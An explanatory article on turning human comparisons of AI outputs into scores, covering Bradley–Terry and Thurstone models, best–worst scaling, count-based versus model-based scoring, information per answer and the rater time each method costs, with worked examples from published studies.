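# Ranking AI Outputs from Human Comparisons: Best–Worst Choices, Rater Time and Rater Consistency

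## Why raters are asked to compare, and how a choice becomes a score

Comparative judgement measures quality by having people compare things with each other instead of marking each one separately. Psychologists gave it a mathematical basis in the 1920s, using lifted weights, shades of grey and handwriting samples as examples. Developers of AI systems now use it to find out how good people think an output is. An output is anything the system produces, such as a response, a summary, an image or a spoken sentence. The people who compare outputs are called raters, and they have little time.

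A rater might have ten minutes to judge eight outputs, all answers to the same prompt (the user's typed request). She could mark each output from 1 to 5, which leaves 75 seconds apiece. She could pick the better output in every pair, but eight outputs make 28 pairs, which leaves about 21 seconds for each. She could also name the single best, put all eight in order, or use best–worst scaling, which means picking only the best and the worst from a few at a time. Whichever method she uses, someone then has to turn her answers into numbers.

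### What the judgements are for

One use is training. A language model learns by imitating text, but that alone does not teach it to respond as people want, and nobody can write down a formula for a good response. So developers collect human preferences and fit a second model to them, called the reward model. It takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number that estimates how highly raters would value the output. The developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model makes it practical because it can score far more outputs than any group of raters could read.

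Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, worked with short clips of an agent's behaviour instead of text. They wanted behaviour that a human overseer prefers, while asking the overseer as few questions as possible. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives another reason to ask people to choose, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Many projects now use the judgements of other AI models, and Lambert writes that outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI judgements goes into the latest systems.

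The other use is ranking whole systems. On the public website Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, two anonymous models respond, and the visitor votes for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote and counts only votes cast while the models were anonymous. It then uses those votes to rank the models. The scores are calculated the same way as scores for single outputs, but each applies to a whole system.

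### Marks against comparisons

Raters could give each output its own mark on a rating scale, but they use such scales differently. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists in Chinese painting mark paintings from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The specialists had all studied reference examples for every level beforehand and could look back at them while they worked. Even so, one specialist's marks averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65, and the share of extreme marks, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% for one specialist to 81% for another. Some of that spread may come from the paintings, since each panel of five saw a different category. But when a severe rater marks one output and a generous rater marks another, the difference between the marks partly reflects the raters.

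The same rater can also score the same item differently at different times. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked workers to rate words and phrases on a nine-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive, and later gave some of the same items to the same workers again. When the two scores differed, the average difference was 1.27 points, and differences became more common as the time between ratings grew. *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (2018) points out a problem with rating scales themselves. The steps between the labels of a five-level scale may not be equal, and two items with the same label may not be equally good.

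A comparison avoids most of this, because a severe rater and a generous one can agree on which of two outputs is better. But it doesn't record how good the outputs are in absolute terms. If all eight outputs in the ten-minute task recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, the rater can still pick a winner, and her choice will be recorded just as it would be if all eight were excellent. Lambert makes the same point about training data, where the chosen response is often just the least bad of those shown.

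Some designers add answer options to recover a little information about absolute quality. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a test of speech systems for Indian languages, raters who heard two recordings could name a winner or answer "Both Good" or "Both Bad". The extra options help anyone reading the individual votes, but the ranking that the researchers fitted to those votes still shows only how the systems compare with one another.

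The evidence favours comparison over marking for getting the order right, with reservations. Zhao and colleagues measured agreement among their specialists with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. It was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for marks. The specialists made 45,900 comparisons and gave only 3,750 marks, but comparison kept its advantage when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. A smaller concern is that all the specialists did the marking first, so they already knew the paintings when they compared them.

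Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Fifty-one lawyers judged them, on some tasks by comparing pairs and on others by awarding points against an expert's checklist. The comparisons favoured the output of intended higher quality 66.9% of the time. The checklist totals did so 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, which is not much better than chance. But the better outputs also tended to be longer. When the researchers rewrote the weaker outputs to reverse which of the two was longer, they estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the advantage above chance. They note that length may be part of quality in legal work. Even so, the result is weaker evidence for comparison than it first appears. A points checklist is also more elaborate than a 1-to-5 scale, so the result may not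 apply to such scales.

However, *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) found that overall scores ranked systems more reliably than pairwise comparisons did. The study simulated both approaches with automatic metrics instead of human raters. Pairwise comparison was better at identifying strong systems whose overall scores were lowered by a few serious errors, but it needed more comparisons when ties were frequent. The scores came from a formula that applies the same scale to every output, which human raters fail to do, so the finding seems more relevant to benchmarks than to human ratings.

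Comparisons and marks can also be combined. Zhao and colleagues used the comparisons to set the order of the scores, and used a handful of paintings whose marks the specialists closely agreed on to set their level.

### From a choice to a score

Turning choices into scores requires an account of how raters choose. The usual account starts with utility, a number for how much a rater values an output. Raters sometimes reverse their choice when shown the same pair on another day, so the output with the higher utility doesn't always win.

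In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone built a theory on this inconsistency. He proposed that a person's impression of a thing varies from one occasion to the next around a most common value, and that the person picks whichever thing makes the stronger impression at the time. This is now called a random utility model, in which each output has a fixed utility, chance adds noise to it, and the rater picks the output with the highest total.

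Suppose output A has a slightly higher utility than output B. The noise will often be large enough to reverse them, and B will win many of the comparisons. If A's utility is much higher, a reversal takes an unusual piece of luck and B will rarely win. So the frequency of reversals shows how far apart the two are, measured against the size of the noise. Thurstone's law puts this into a formula. Write *a* and *b* for the two utilities, *s* and *t* for the standard deviations of the noise on each, and *r* for the correlation between the two noises. Then

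a − b = x · √(s² + t² − 2rst)

where *x* is the point on the standard normal curve that has, to its left, the share of comparisons that A won. In the simplest version the noises are uncorrelated and equally large, and their common standard deviation serves as the unit. The distance is then 1.41 times *x*. If A wins 73% of the time, *x* is about 0.61 and A stands about 0.87 units above B.

Most work on AI outputs uses a close relative, the Bradley–Terry model, which replaces the normal curve with the logistic curve and so gives a simpler formula:

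P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁽ᵃ⁻ᵇ⁾)

With utilities of 1 and 0, the chance that A wins is 2.718 / 3.718, or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, a difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal utilities give 50%. Utilities of 101 and 100 also give 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. Adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, so the absolute level is still missing. Ralph Bradley, one of the two statisticians the model is named after, looked back on it three decades later in *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982). He credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with proposing it first, in 1929, for chess players, and reports that it and Thurstone's simplest version give very similar results in practice.

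Fitting the model means running the formula backwards, from the observed choices to the scores that make those choices most probable. Bradley's worked example is a taste test of four variants of a product, with 372 comparisons in all. Variant 2 beat variant 1 in 112 of 140 tastings, and nobody compared variant 3 with variant 4. The calculation uses strengths, a strength being *e* raised to the power of the utility:

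1. Give every variant the same strength, 0.25.
2. For each comparison that a variant took part in, divide 1 by the sum of the two strengths involved, and add up the results. Divide the variant's number of wins by that total. A win against a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win against a weak one.
3. Rescale the new strengths so that they add up to 1, and repeat from step 2 until they stop changing.

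After about ten rounds the strengths settle at 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. With these strengths, the model predicts that variant 2 would beat variant 1 in 83% of tastings, against 80% in the data. It also predicts that variant 3 would beat variant 4 about 62% of the time, although no one tasted the two together. Such predictions make comparison practical for large collections, where raters can never see every pair, but they are reliable only if the model fits. Bradley tested the fit for these data and found no reason to doubt it.

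### When every judgement agrees

Perfectly consistent choices can't determine the distance between two utilities, because that distance is estimated from how inconsistent the choices are. Suppose A beats B in ten comparisons out of ten. If A's utility is higher by 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives that record a probability of about 4%. A difference of 3 raises the probability to 62%, and a difference of 5 to 94%. A larger difference always fits the record better, so the best-fitting difference is infinite. If A instead wins nine of the ten, the best-fitting difference is 2.2.

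The same thing happens with a whole set if all 28 pairwise choices of the rater with eight outputs agree with a single order. The choices determine the order, but the fitted scores spread apart without limit. Analysts can keep the scores finite by adding a penalty on large values, but the size of the gaps then depends on the penalty rather than on the rater. The problem can also affect only part of a set. Bradley considers a version of the taste test in which variants 2 and 3 always beat variants 1 and 4. The strengths of 1 and 4 then fall to zero, even though the tastings of 1 against 4 still provide some evidence about which of those two is better.

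Bradley thought such cases unusual, and they probably are in taste tests with dozens of tastings per pair. But a rater of AI outputs typically sees a pair only once, so ten minutes of her choices can produce a good ranking while giving almost no information about whether the best output is slightly or vastly better than the next.

Even finite distances depend on the assumption that the noise is equally large for every output. Thurstone's companion paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, gives a counterexample with three specimens. B beats A in 71% of judgements and C beats B in 71%, yet one gap is only two-thirds as large as the other, because impressions of some specimens vary more than those of others. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same percentages would make the gaps equal.

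### One stable utility for each output

All of this arithmetic assumes that each output has one utility, which stays the same whatever else is on the screen, while the noise varies around it. Thurstone knew this assumption could fail, because an unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse. He expected the effect to be slight for things as complex as handwriting, and left it out of the simpler versions of his model.

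The utility must also be the same for every rater included in the fit. Thurstone's law in its basic form describes one person who judges each pair many times, but almost no one collects judgements of AI outputs that way. Developers pool single choices from many people, so the noise in the model has to cover both each rater's inconsistency and the differences between raters. Thurstone saw that this required an extra assumption, which he thought safe provided that the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. If A wins 73% of the votes against B, every rater may lean mildly towards A, or 73% of the raters may always choose A while the other 27% always choose B. The model gives A a lead of 1 in both cases, and if each rater has judged the pair only once, there is no way to tell from the votes on that pair which is true.

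## Best–worst choices: what they reveal and how they are scored

In best–worst scaling, a rater looks at a small set of outputs, usually four, and picks the best and the worst without ranking the others. She then moves on to another set. Over many sets, each output appears several times, alongside different outputs.

Jordan Louviere, who studied consumer choice, devised the method in 1987 at the University of Alberta. When people pick only their favourite from each set, their choices reveal little about items that are nobody's favourite. Having them pick the worst item too fills in the bottom of the scale without extra sets. Louviere, Lings and colleagues (2013), in *An introduction to the application of (case 1) best–worst scaling*, credit a 1992 article by Finn and Louviere with introducing the method. The mathematical psychologist Anthony Marley had already suggested in his doctoral thesis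 that the superior and inferior items in a list might be worth studying, and he later joined Louviere to work out the theory. Marley and Louviere (2005), in *Some probabilistic models of best, worst, and best–worst choices*, developed three overlapping classes of probability models.

In one variant of the method, people pick the best and worst features of a single item. *Probabilistic Models of Set-Dependent and Attribute-Level Best-Worst Choice* (Marley, Flynn and Louviere, 2008) describes a study in which 60 patients read about possible skin-clinic appointments and marked the best and worst thing about each. Raters could judge the features of one AI response in the same way, such as its accuracy and tone. Everything below concerns whole outputs.

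Best–worst scaling falls between asking a rater to pick only the best output in a set and asking for a full ranking. With two outputs, naming the best and the worst is the same as choosing the better of the pair. With three, it gives the full ranking, because only one output is left for the middle. With four or more, it gives more information than a single pick but leaves the order of the middle outputs unknown.

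Best–worst scaling is easily confused with the Best Worst Method, which Jafar Rezaei proposed in 2015 to help decision-makers weigh criteria such as price and safety. In Rezaei's method, the decision-maker names the most and least important criteria. She then rates, often from 1 to 9, how strongly she prefers the most important criterion to each of the others, and each of the others to the least important. An optimisation turns these ratings into weights. In best–worst scaling, the rater gives no numbers, and the analyst infers strength of preference from how often she picks each output as best or worst.

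### What one answer reveals

In a set of *k* outputs, the best one beats the other k − 1, and the worst one loses to the other k − 1. Both counts include the pair of the best and the worst, so one has to come off the total. The two picks therefore settle

2(k − 1) − 1 = 2k − 3

pairs, out of k(k − 1)/2 in the set. With four outputs that makes five pairs out of six. If the rater picks A as best and D as worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D. Only B against C stays open. Larger sets leave more open: the two picks settle 7 of 10 pairs among five outputs and 13 of 28 among eight.

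Bits are another measure of the information in an answer. A yes-or-no question yields one bit when both answers are equally likely, and a question with *n* equally likely answers yields log₂ n bits. The figures below are for four outputs, with a single pair for comparison.

| Request to the rater | Possible answers | Maximum information | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 2 | 1 bit | 1 of 1 |
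| Best of four | 4 | 2 bits | 3 of 6 |
| Best and worst of four | 12 | 3.58 bits | 5 of 6 |
| Full ranking of four | 24 | 4.58 bits | 6 of 6 |

Picking the best of four outputs gives 2 bits of information. Picking the worst of the remaining three adds 1.58 bits, and ordering the middle two adds 1 more. Whether an extra pick is worth having also depends on how long it takes the rater.

Choosing the best and worst of four outputs captures 78% of the maximum information in a full ranking. With eight outputs, there are 56 possible best–worst answers but 40,320 possible rankings, so the share drops to 38%, which is one argument for using small sets.

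The bit counts in the table are upper limits, reached only if every possible answer is equally likely beforehand. If the analyst has good reason to expect A to win, learning that A won adds little. The counts also include the noise that is part of every answer.

In a small example, noise removes roughly two-thirds of the information in each answer. Four outputs have utilities of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and an analyst knows these numbers but not which output has which. The rater's judgements contain the noise that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Comparing two of the outputs, drawn at random, gives the analyst an average of only 0.36 bits about which output is which. Picking the best of four gives 0.63 bits, picking the best and the worst gives 1.21, and ranking all four gives 1.40. Picking the worst as well as the best therefore nearly doubles the information, while ordering the middle two adds only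 about 15% more. Other spacings of the utilities would give other figures, but the general pattern favours asking for both the best and the worst.

Louviere and colleagues rely on the assumption that people pick the extremes of a set more reliably than they order its middle. If so, ordering the middle is worth even less than in this calculation, where the noise is the same for every output.

### Why five pairs are not five votes

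Treating the five settled pairs as five separate comparisons is convenient and often gives sensible scores, but it exaggerates the amount of evidence. In the method Louviere and colleagues describe, the analyst lists the implied pairs, marks the winner of each, and feeds the list to standard software for analysing choices.

All five pairs come from two picks. A rater who misreads an output and wrongly names it best gets one of its pairs wrong if it is really second best, and all three wrong if it is really the worst. Five separate comparisons could contradict one another, with a rater preferring A to B, B to D and D to A, but a best–worst answer cannot contain such a loop. It has only 12 possible outcomes, compared with 32 for five separate comparisons. Software that treats the implied pairs as independent votes will therefore report margins of error that are too narrow.

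The open pair consists of the two outputs that the rater picked as neither best nor worst. These are often close in quality, so the implied pairs tend to leave out close contests. With the same four utilities, the output at 1 should beat the output at 0 in 73% of direct comparisons. If both picks come from a single noisy ranking, it wins in 76% of the best–worst answers that settle this pair. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the implied pairs will therefore slightly overestimate the gap here, but I don't expect this to change many rankings.

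### Scoring by counting

The simplest way to score best–worst answers needs no model. For each output,

score = (times best − times worst) / times shown

A score of 1 means raters picked the output as best every time they saw it, and −1 means they picked it as worst every time. As an example, one rater judges five summaries of the same article, A to E, in five sets of four, each leaving out a different summary.

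| Set | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A | D |
| A, B, C, E | B | E |
| A, B, D, E | A | E |
| A, C, D, E | A | E |
| B, C, D, E | B | E |

She prefers A to B in two sets and B to A in one, and is otherwise consistent. Counting gives these scores:

| Summary | Times best | Times worst | Times shown | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.75 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
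| D | 0 | 1 | 4 | −0.25 |
| E | 0 | 4 | 4 | −1 |

With sets of four, an output's best-minus-worst count equals its net implied wins (wins minus losses) divided by three. In each set, the best output wins three pairs and the worst loses three. Each middle output beats the worst and loses to the best, so its net is zero.

A score of 0 is ambiguous. Summary C scores 0 because the rater never picked it as best or worst, but an output that half the raters call best and the other half call worst would also score 0. The two columns of counts show which case applies, so it makes sense to keep them next to the score.

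Many outputs in the middle of the ranking score zero when sets are large and raters are consistent. If a rater sees eight outputs at once, six of them are picked as neither best nor worst. Louviere and colleagues suggest then asking for the second best and second worst, and continuing with the outputs that are left until the ranking is detailed enough for the purpose. The simple count then no longer applies, and the analyst has to fit a model. Louviere and colleagues also advise caution about drawing conclusions from the counts about a single person, because one person's middle items often tie.

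Best–worst scores can take only a limited number of values. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling*, Haider, Perschl and Rehbein (2025) used language models instead of human raters to compare 1,000 short notes from an 1845 survey, in which Bavarian foresters described how common various animals were. The models compared the notes in sets of four for the abundance they described. Each note appeared in eight sets, so its score had only 17 possible values, and an average of about 59 notes shared each one. The researchers then trained a model that predicted the scores fairly well. Scores like these are fine for sorting notes into rough levels, but they would not be enough to find the single best output in a thousand.

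The same study gives some idea of how far to trust a single answer. Seven postgraduates judged samples of the sets, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), averaged 0.59 for the best pick, 0.60 for the worst and 0.43 for both together. Two raters who broadly agree will still often give different complete answers, because both picks have to match. Counting picks over several sets and raters averages out some of these differences.

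### Models of how a rater chooses

A fitted model uses information that the count ignores, namely which outputs appeared together. It needs a rule for how utilities lead to picks. For the best of a set, the usual rule extends the Bradley–Terry formula. With *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for the utilities of A, B, C and D,

P(A best) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ + eᵈ)

With only two outputs, this rule is the Bradley–Terry model. The psychologist Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from the axiom that the ratio of two outputs' chances of winning doesn't depend on which other outputs are in the set. If A is twice as likely as B to win in one set, it is twice as likely as B to win in any other set that contains both.

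The Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking by applying this rule repeatedly. The rater picks the best output, sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and carries on to the end:

P(A, B, C, D in that order) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ + eᵈ) × eᵇ / (eᵇ + eᶜ + eᵈ) × eᶜ / (eᶜ + eᵈ)

With utilities of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the three factors are 0.644, 0.665 and 0.731. The chance of the correct full ranking is their product, 0.31.

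For best–worst answers, the maximum-difference model uses the gap between the two picks. In the form that Marley and colleagues give, written here with utilities,

P(A best, D worst) = e⁽ᵃ⁻ᵈ⁾ / S

where S is the sum of e⁽ᵇᵉˢᵗ ⁻ ʷᵒʳˢᵗ⁾, the same expression for the utilities of the two picks, over all 12 possible answers. With the four utilities above, the gap between A and D is 3, and e³ is 20.09. The sum over the 12 answers is 44.44. The chance that the rater picks the top output as best and the bottom one as worst is therefore 20.09 / 44.44, or about 0.45. A rater who picked at random would give that answer one time in 12, or 8% of the time.

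The sequential model splits the answer into two steps. The rater picks the best of all four by Luce's rule and then picks the worst of the remaining three by the same rule with the signs of the utilities reversed:

P(A best, D worst) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ + eᵈ) × e⁻ᵈ / (e⁻ᵇ + e⁻ᶜ + e⁻ᵈ)

The two factors are 0.644 and 0.665, and their product is about 0.43.

The names cause some confusion. De Palma and Kilani (2023) report in *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models* that most software packages use the label "MaxDiff" for the sequential model. An analyst who sees that label should check which formula the program fits.

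Each model implies a different mental procedure. Under the maximum-difference model, the rater considers every possible best–worst pair and picks the one with the widest gap. There are 12 such pairs for four outputs and 56 for eight, which hardly anyone would work through, and people who have done these tasks mostly report picking either the best or the worst first. The sequential model fits those reports better, and a survey can enforce it by asking for the best first and then removing it from the screen. But the model assumes that the rater makes a fresh judgement, with new noise, when she picks the worst, and that she uses the same utilities for both picks. Huls, Lancsar and colleagues, in *Two for the price of one*, found that first and second choices differed.

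A third possibility is that the rater forms a complete ranking and reports only its two ends. Two rankings put A first and D last. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the order A, B, C, D has probability 0.313 and the order A, C, B, D has probability 0.139, so the probability of choosing A as best and D as worst is 0.452. The table compares the three accounts for four of the possible answers.

| Answer | Maximum difference | Best, then worst | One complete ranking |
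|---|---|---|---|
| A best, D worst | 45.2% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| B best, D worst | 16.6% | 16.7% | 17.2% |
| A best, C worst | 16.6% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| D best, A worst | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The probabilities are so close that it would take well over a thousand answers to sets like this one to tell the first two models apart. The largest relative difference is in complete reversals, which are rare under all three models. For most practical purposes, the choice of model matters less than the number of answers and the mix of outputs in the sets.

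The differences still matter in theory. De Palma and Kilani prove that if a rater has one ranking in mind on each occasion, her best picks and her worst picks cannot both follow Luce's rule, unless every output is equally likely to win. The gaps between the four utilities are the same from either end, but it still matters whether the rater is asked for the best or the worst. Under the Plackett–Luce model, A comes first 64% of the time and D comes last 70% of the time, whereas Luce's rule with the signs reversed would put D last only 64% of the time.

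### When the count is enough

Under the maximum-difference model, the best-minus-worst counts contain all the information in the answers about the utilities. The logarithm of the probability of one answer is the utility of the best output, minus the utility of the worst, minus a term that depends only on which outputs were in the set. When these logarithms are summed over all the answers, each utility is multiplied by the number of times that output was best minus the number of times it was worst. Two raters who judge the same sets and produce the same counts therefore get the same estimated utilities, even if their individual answers differ. Louviere and colleagues credit the proof to Marley and Louviere. The result does not hold exactly for the sequential model, where the choice of worst also depends on which output the rater has already removed.

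The analyst can calculate the utilities from the counts and the list of sets, but the counts are not themselves the utilities. The count works as a score by itself when the sets are balanced, so that every output appears equally often and appears with every other output equally often. The five sets of summaries are balanced in this way.

Louviere and colleagues tested the shortcut on weekend trips. They asked 420 Sydney residents which of three destinations they were most and least likely to visit, in ten balanced sets covering six destinations. The best-minus-worst counts lay close to a straight line when plotted against the estimates from each of three regression models. A straight line relating the counts to the number of trips people reported having taken accounted for 86% of the variation (R² = 0.86). Six destinations are few points for such a line, but the theory predicts that counts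 and models will agree in a balanced design. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* also scored its words and phrases by counting, because earlier work had found the results similar to those of fitted models.

As with pairs, perfectly consistent answers show only the order of the items, not how far apart they are, though the counts can make it look otherwise. If the rater of the five summaries had never reversed herself, the scores would have been 1, 0.25, 0, −0.25 and −1, and the spacing would have come entirely from the design of the sets.

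Fitting the maximum-difference model to her actual answers gives a finite distance only between summaries A and B. Summary E was worst every time it appeared, so its best-fitting utility is minus infinity. Once E is set aside, the same happens to D, and then to C. A beat B in two of their three decisive meetings, which gives a gap of 0.69. A penalty on large values would again keep the estimates finite, but Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, show that the most common penalty can lead to substantial bias when a program chooses the comparisons as it goes along. For a handful of answers from one rater, it is safer to report only the order, without the distances.

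Counting causes larger errors when some outputs face stronger opponents than others. Suppose an output with a utility of 0 always appears with three outputs at −1. Under the maximum-difference model, the rater picks it as best 53% of the time and as worst 7% of the time, for an average score of 0.46. If the other three are at 1 instead, its average score falls to −0.46, a drop of almost half the scale, even though its utility is still 0.

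Dividing an item's score by the number of times it was shown corrects for unequal numbers of appearances, but not for the strength of its rivals. Louviere and colleagues needed this correction in a second study, in which 529 academics judged marketing journals. Each academic saw one randomly assigned group of nine journals, and some groups drew many more respondents than others. Without the correction, a journal shown twice as often would have had twice the chance to collect picks. But a journal that mostly met weak rivals would look better than it should even after the correction.

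A different formula for the score has the same limitation. Lipovetsky and Conklin proposed taking the logarithm of (1 + score) / (1 − score), which stretches out scores near the ends of the scale. *A formal and empirical comparison of two score measures for best–worst scaling* (Marley, Islam and Hawkins, 2016) compares it with the ordinary count. In the example of unequal opponents, the formula turns 0.46 into 1 and −0.46 into −1, which are exactly the gaps between the output and its companions. The analyst still has to know how good the companions were to work out how good the output is.

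A fitted model can make that adjustment because it estimates the utilities of all the outputs together, but it needs sets that overlap. If raters judge four strong outputs in one set and four weak ones in another, the best of the weak outputs scores 1 and the worst of the strong ones scores −1. No model can correct this from those answers, since no rater has compared a strong output with a weak one. Once some sets contain outputs from both groups, the model can put all eight on one scale, while the plain count still depends on both an output's quality and the outputs it was compared with.

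In large collections, each output can be compared with only a few others, so it is hard to avoid giving some outputs stronger opponents than others. *Scoring best-worst data in unbalanced many-item designs* (Hollis, 2018) addresses this problem. One approach borrows the Elo system from chess. It processes the implied pairs one at a time, raising the winner's rating and lowering the loser's. The change is larger when the result is a surprise, so beating a strong output raises a rating more than beating a weak one. However, the ratings depend somewhat on the order in which the pairs are processed, and the method treats the five pairs from each answer as five separate games.

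## What each method costs in rater time

A best–worst answer about four outputs settles five of the six pairs, but it takes longer than a choice between two. Researchers often compare methods by the number of answers needed for a reliable ranking rather than by the time those answers take, and only a few have timed the raters.

### Information per output read

When outputs are long, raters probably spend most of their time reading. If they spent all of it reading, the most efficient method would be the one that yields the most information per output read. The table shows the information in each answer divided by the number of outputs on the screen. The last column shows the same calculation for the noisy example above, in which the four utilities are 2, 1, 0 and −1.

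| Request to the rater | Outputs read | Maximum bits per output read | Bits per output read, noisy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 2 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Best of four | 4 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Best and worst of four | 4 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Full ranking of four | 4 | 1.15 | 0.35 |

Picking only the best of four outputs is no more efficient than comparing a pair, because the rater reads twice as much for twice the information. Naming the worst as well adds information without any more reading. Best–worst answers give the most information per output read when the set has four outputs. Sets of three or five give at most 0.86 bits per output, and sets of eight give 0.73.

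Raters also have to read the prompt. If it is as long as an output and the rater rereads it for every question, a pair yields at most 0.33 bits per text read and a best–worst answer at most 0.72. Larger sets therefore have an advantage when prompts are long. But a rater who sees the same output in several pairs may remember it, and the later pairs then require less reading than the table assumes.

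The table's figures also leave out rereading. Four long responses are harder to remember than two, and the rater may have forgotten the first by the end of the fourth. If she reads all four twice, the best–worst figure falls to 0.45 bits per reading, which is less than a pair yields when read once. The figures also leave out the time she spends deciding, which is longer when two outputs are about equally bad.

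A best–worst answer about four outputs contains at most 3.58 times as much information as a choice between two, so it saves time only if it takes less than about 3.6 times as long. In the noisy example, the limit is 3.4. A developer can time a few raters on both tasks and compare the ratio of the times with the limit.

### Words, phrases and summaries

The best-known evidence that best–worst scaling is efficient comes from *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, which counted effort in answers rather than minutes. The paper used split-half reliability as its measure. To calculate this, an analyst randomly divides the answers into two halves, computes a set of scores from each, and correlates the two sets. A correlation near 1 means that a second group of similar raters would probably produce much the same ranking, but the ranking could still be wrong because both halves can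 share a bias.

The researchers collected judgements of how positive or negative 3,207 terms were. About half were single words and the rest were short phrases such as "nothing wrong". Twenty workers rated each term on the nine-point scale. For best–worst scaling, a program generated about 6,400 sets of four, with every term in eight of them, and ten workers answered each set. Each method therefore produced about 64,000 answers, counting the two picks from one set as one answer. The researchers split the answers 100 times and averaged the correlations.

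Split-half reliability was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. To reach 0.95, the rating scale needed ten ratings per term in each half, while best–worst scaling needed only three answers per term, or about 10,000 answers instead of 32,000. For the same total number of answers, it made little difference whether they came from many sets or from fewer sets that more workers judged.

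Best–worst scaling required fewer answers than the rating scale but more reading. Each answer involved four terms, and there were three times as many answers as terms, so workers read each term 12 times on average, compared with ten times for the rating scale. They read 20% more but made only six picks per term instead of ten ratings. For phrases of two or three words, deciding probably takes longer than reading, so best–worst scaling may well have been faster. For page-long responses, the extra reading could cancel the time saved by making fewer decisions. The researchers did not time the workers or study the mental effort of the two tasks.

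Best–worst scaling had its largest advantage on hard-to-rate terms. For positive phrases containing a negation, its split-half reliability was 0.79, compared with 0.17 for the rating scale. This is some reason to expect an advantage for AI outputs, which are also hard to rate, but they are longer than phrases like "nothing wrong". Psychologists have reported similar gains with single words and photographs of faces, which also take only a moment to look at.

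Results were mixed for news summaries, which are closer to what raters of AI outputs read. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021), raters judged whether summaries agreed with the facts in the source, either on a rating scale or by picking the most and least consistent summary in a set (best–worst scaling). For summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles (CNN/DM), split-half reliability was 0.88 with best–worst scaling and 0.46 with the rating scale. For XSum, another news collection, it was 0.90 with best–worst scaling and 0.93 with the rating scale.

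These figures measure how reliably each method ranked whole summarisation systems. Raters agreed little on individual summaries under either method. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.04 to 0.25. Best–worst scaling had the higher alpha on both collections, though only slightly on XSum.

The researchers left out pairwise comparison because comparing every pair would have taken too much rater time. But fitting a model requires only a fraction of the pairs, and choosing well which outputs to show together reduces the number further.

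### Four methods with the clock running

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues timed their raters. They gave four language models a short passage from their organisation's intranet and asked each model why people conduct listening tests. They kept one good answer and one bad answer from each model, eight texts in all. Twenty people judged the texts, five with each of four methods.

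| Method | Mean time per rater | Criteria | Raters needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-point rating | 26 min | 10 | 13 | €69 |
| Yes-or-no agreement | 33 min | 10 | 160 | €1,044 |
| Best–worst, sets of four | 38 min | 2 | 153 | €1,170 |
| All 28 pairs | 61 min | 10 | 187 | €2,297 |

The fourth column is the estimated number of raters a study would need for a good chance of detecting real differences between the eight texts (adequate statistical power). The cost is that number multiplied by the mean time and the hourly pay of €12.

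On these figures, best–worst scaling takes 17 times as much rater time as rating. Each rater took only 1.4 times as long, and the rest of the gap comes from the estimate that best–worst scaling needs 153 raters and rating needs 13. Popp and colleagues based these estimates on the differences they saw in groups of five. Groups that small give such uncertain results that another five people could have led to a very different number.

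The estimate of 153 raters also seems too high for these texts. One of the bad answers consisted of little more than the letters A to E, and another repeated the same phrase until it broke off. The five best–worst raters gave the top text a net count of +31 and the bottom one −54, on a scale that would run from −70 to +70 if every text appeared equally often. Telling two such different texts apart doesn't take 153 people, although similar texts would need more raters than these two do.

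The times are more trustworthy than the costs, but they cover different amounts of work. In the rating and all-pairs methods, people judged ten criteria, including correctness, fluency and readability, while the best–worst raters judged only honesty and comprehensibility. Dividing the time by the number of criteria gives under 3 minutes per criterion for rating, about 6 for all pairs and 19 for best–worst scaling. By that measure, best–worst scaling was the slowest method, though it was the second slowest by total time.

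However, each best–worst rater had to do a lot of work under this design. She answered 14 sets for each criterion, which put 70 pairs in order, counting repeats, although eight texts form only 28 different pairs. If several raters had shared the sets, each could have answered far fewer. The pairwise raters answered ten questions about each pair after reading it, so they spent less time reading per answer.

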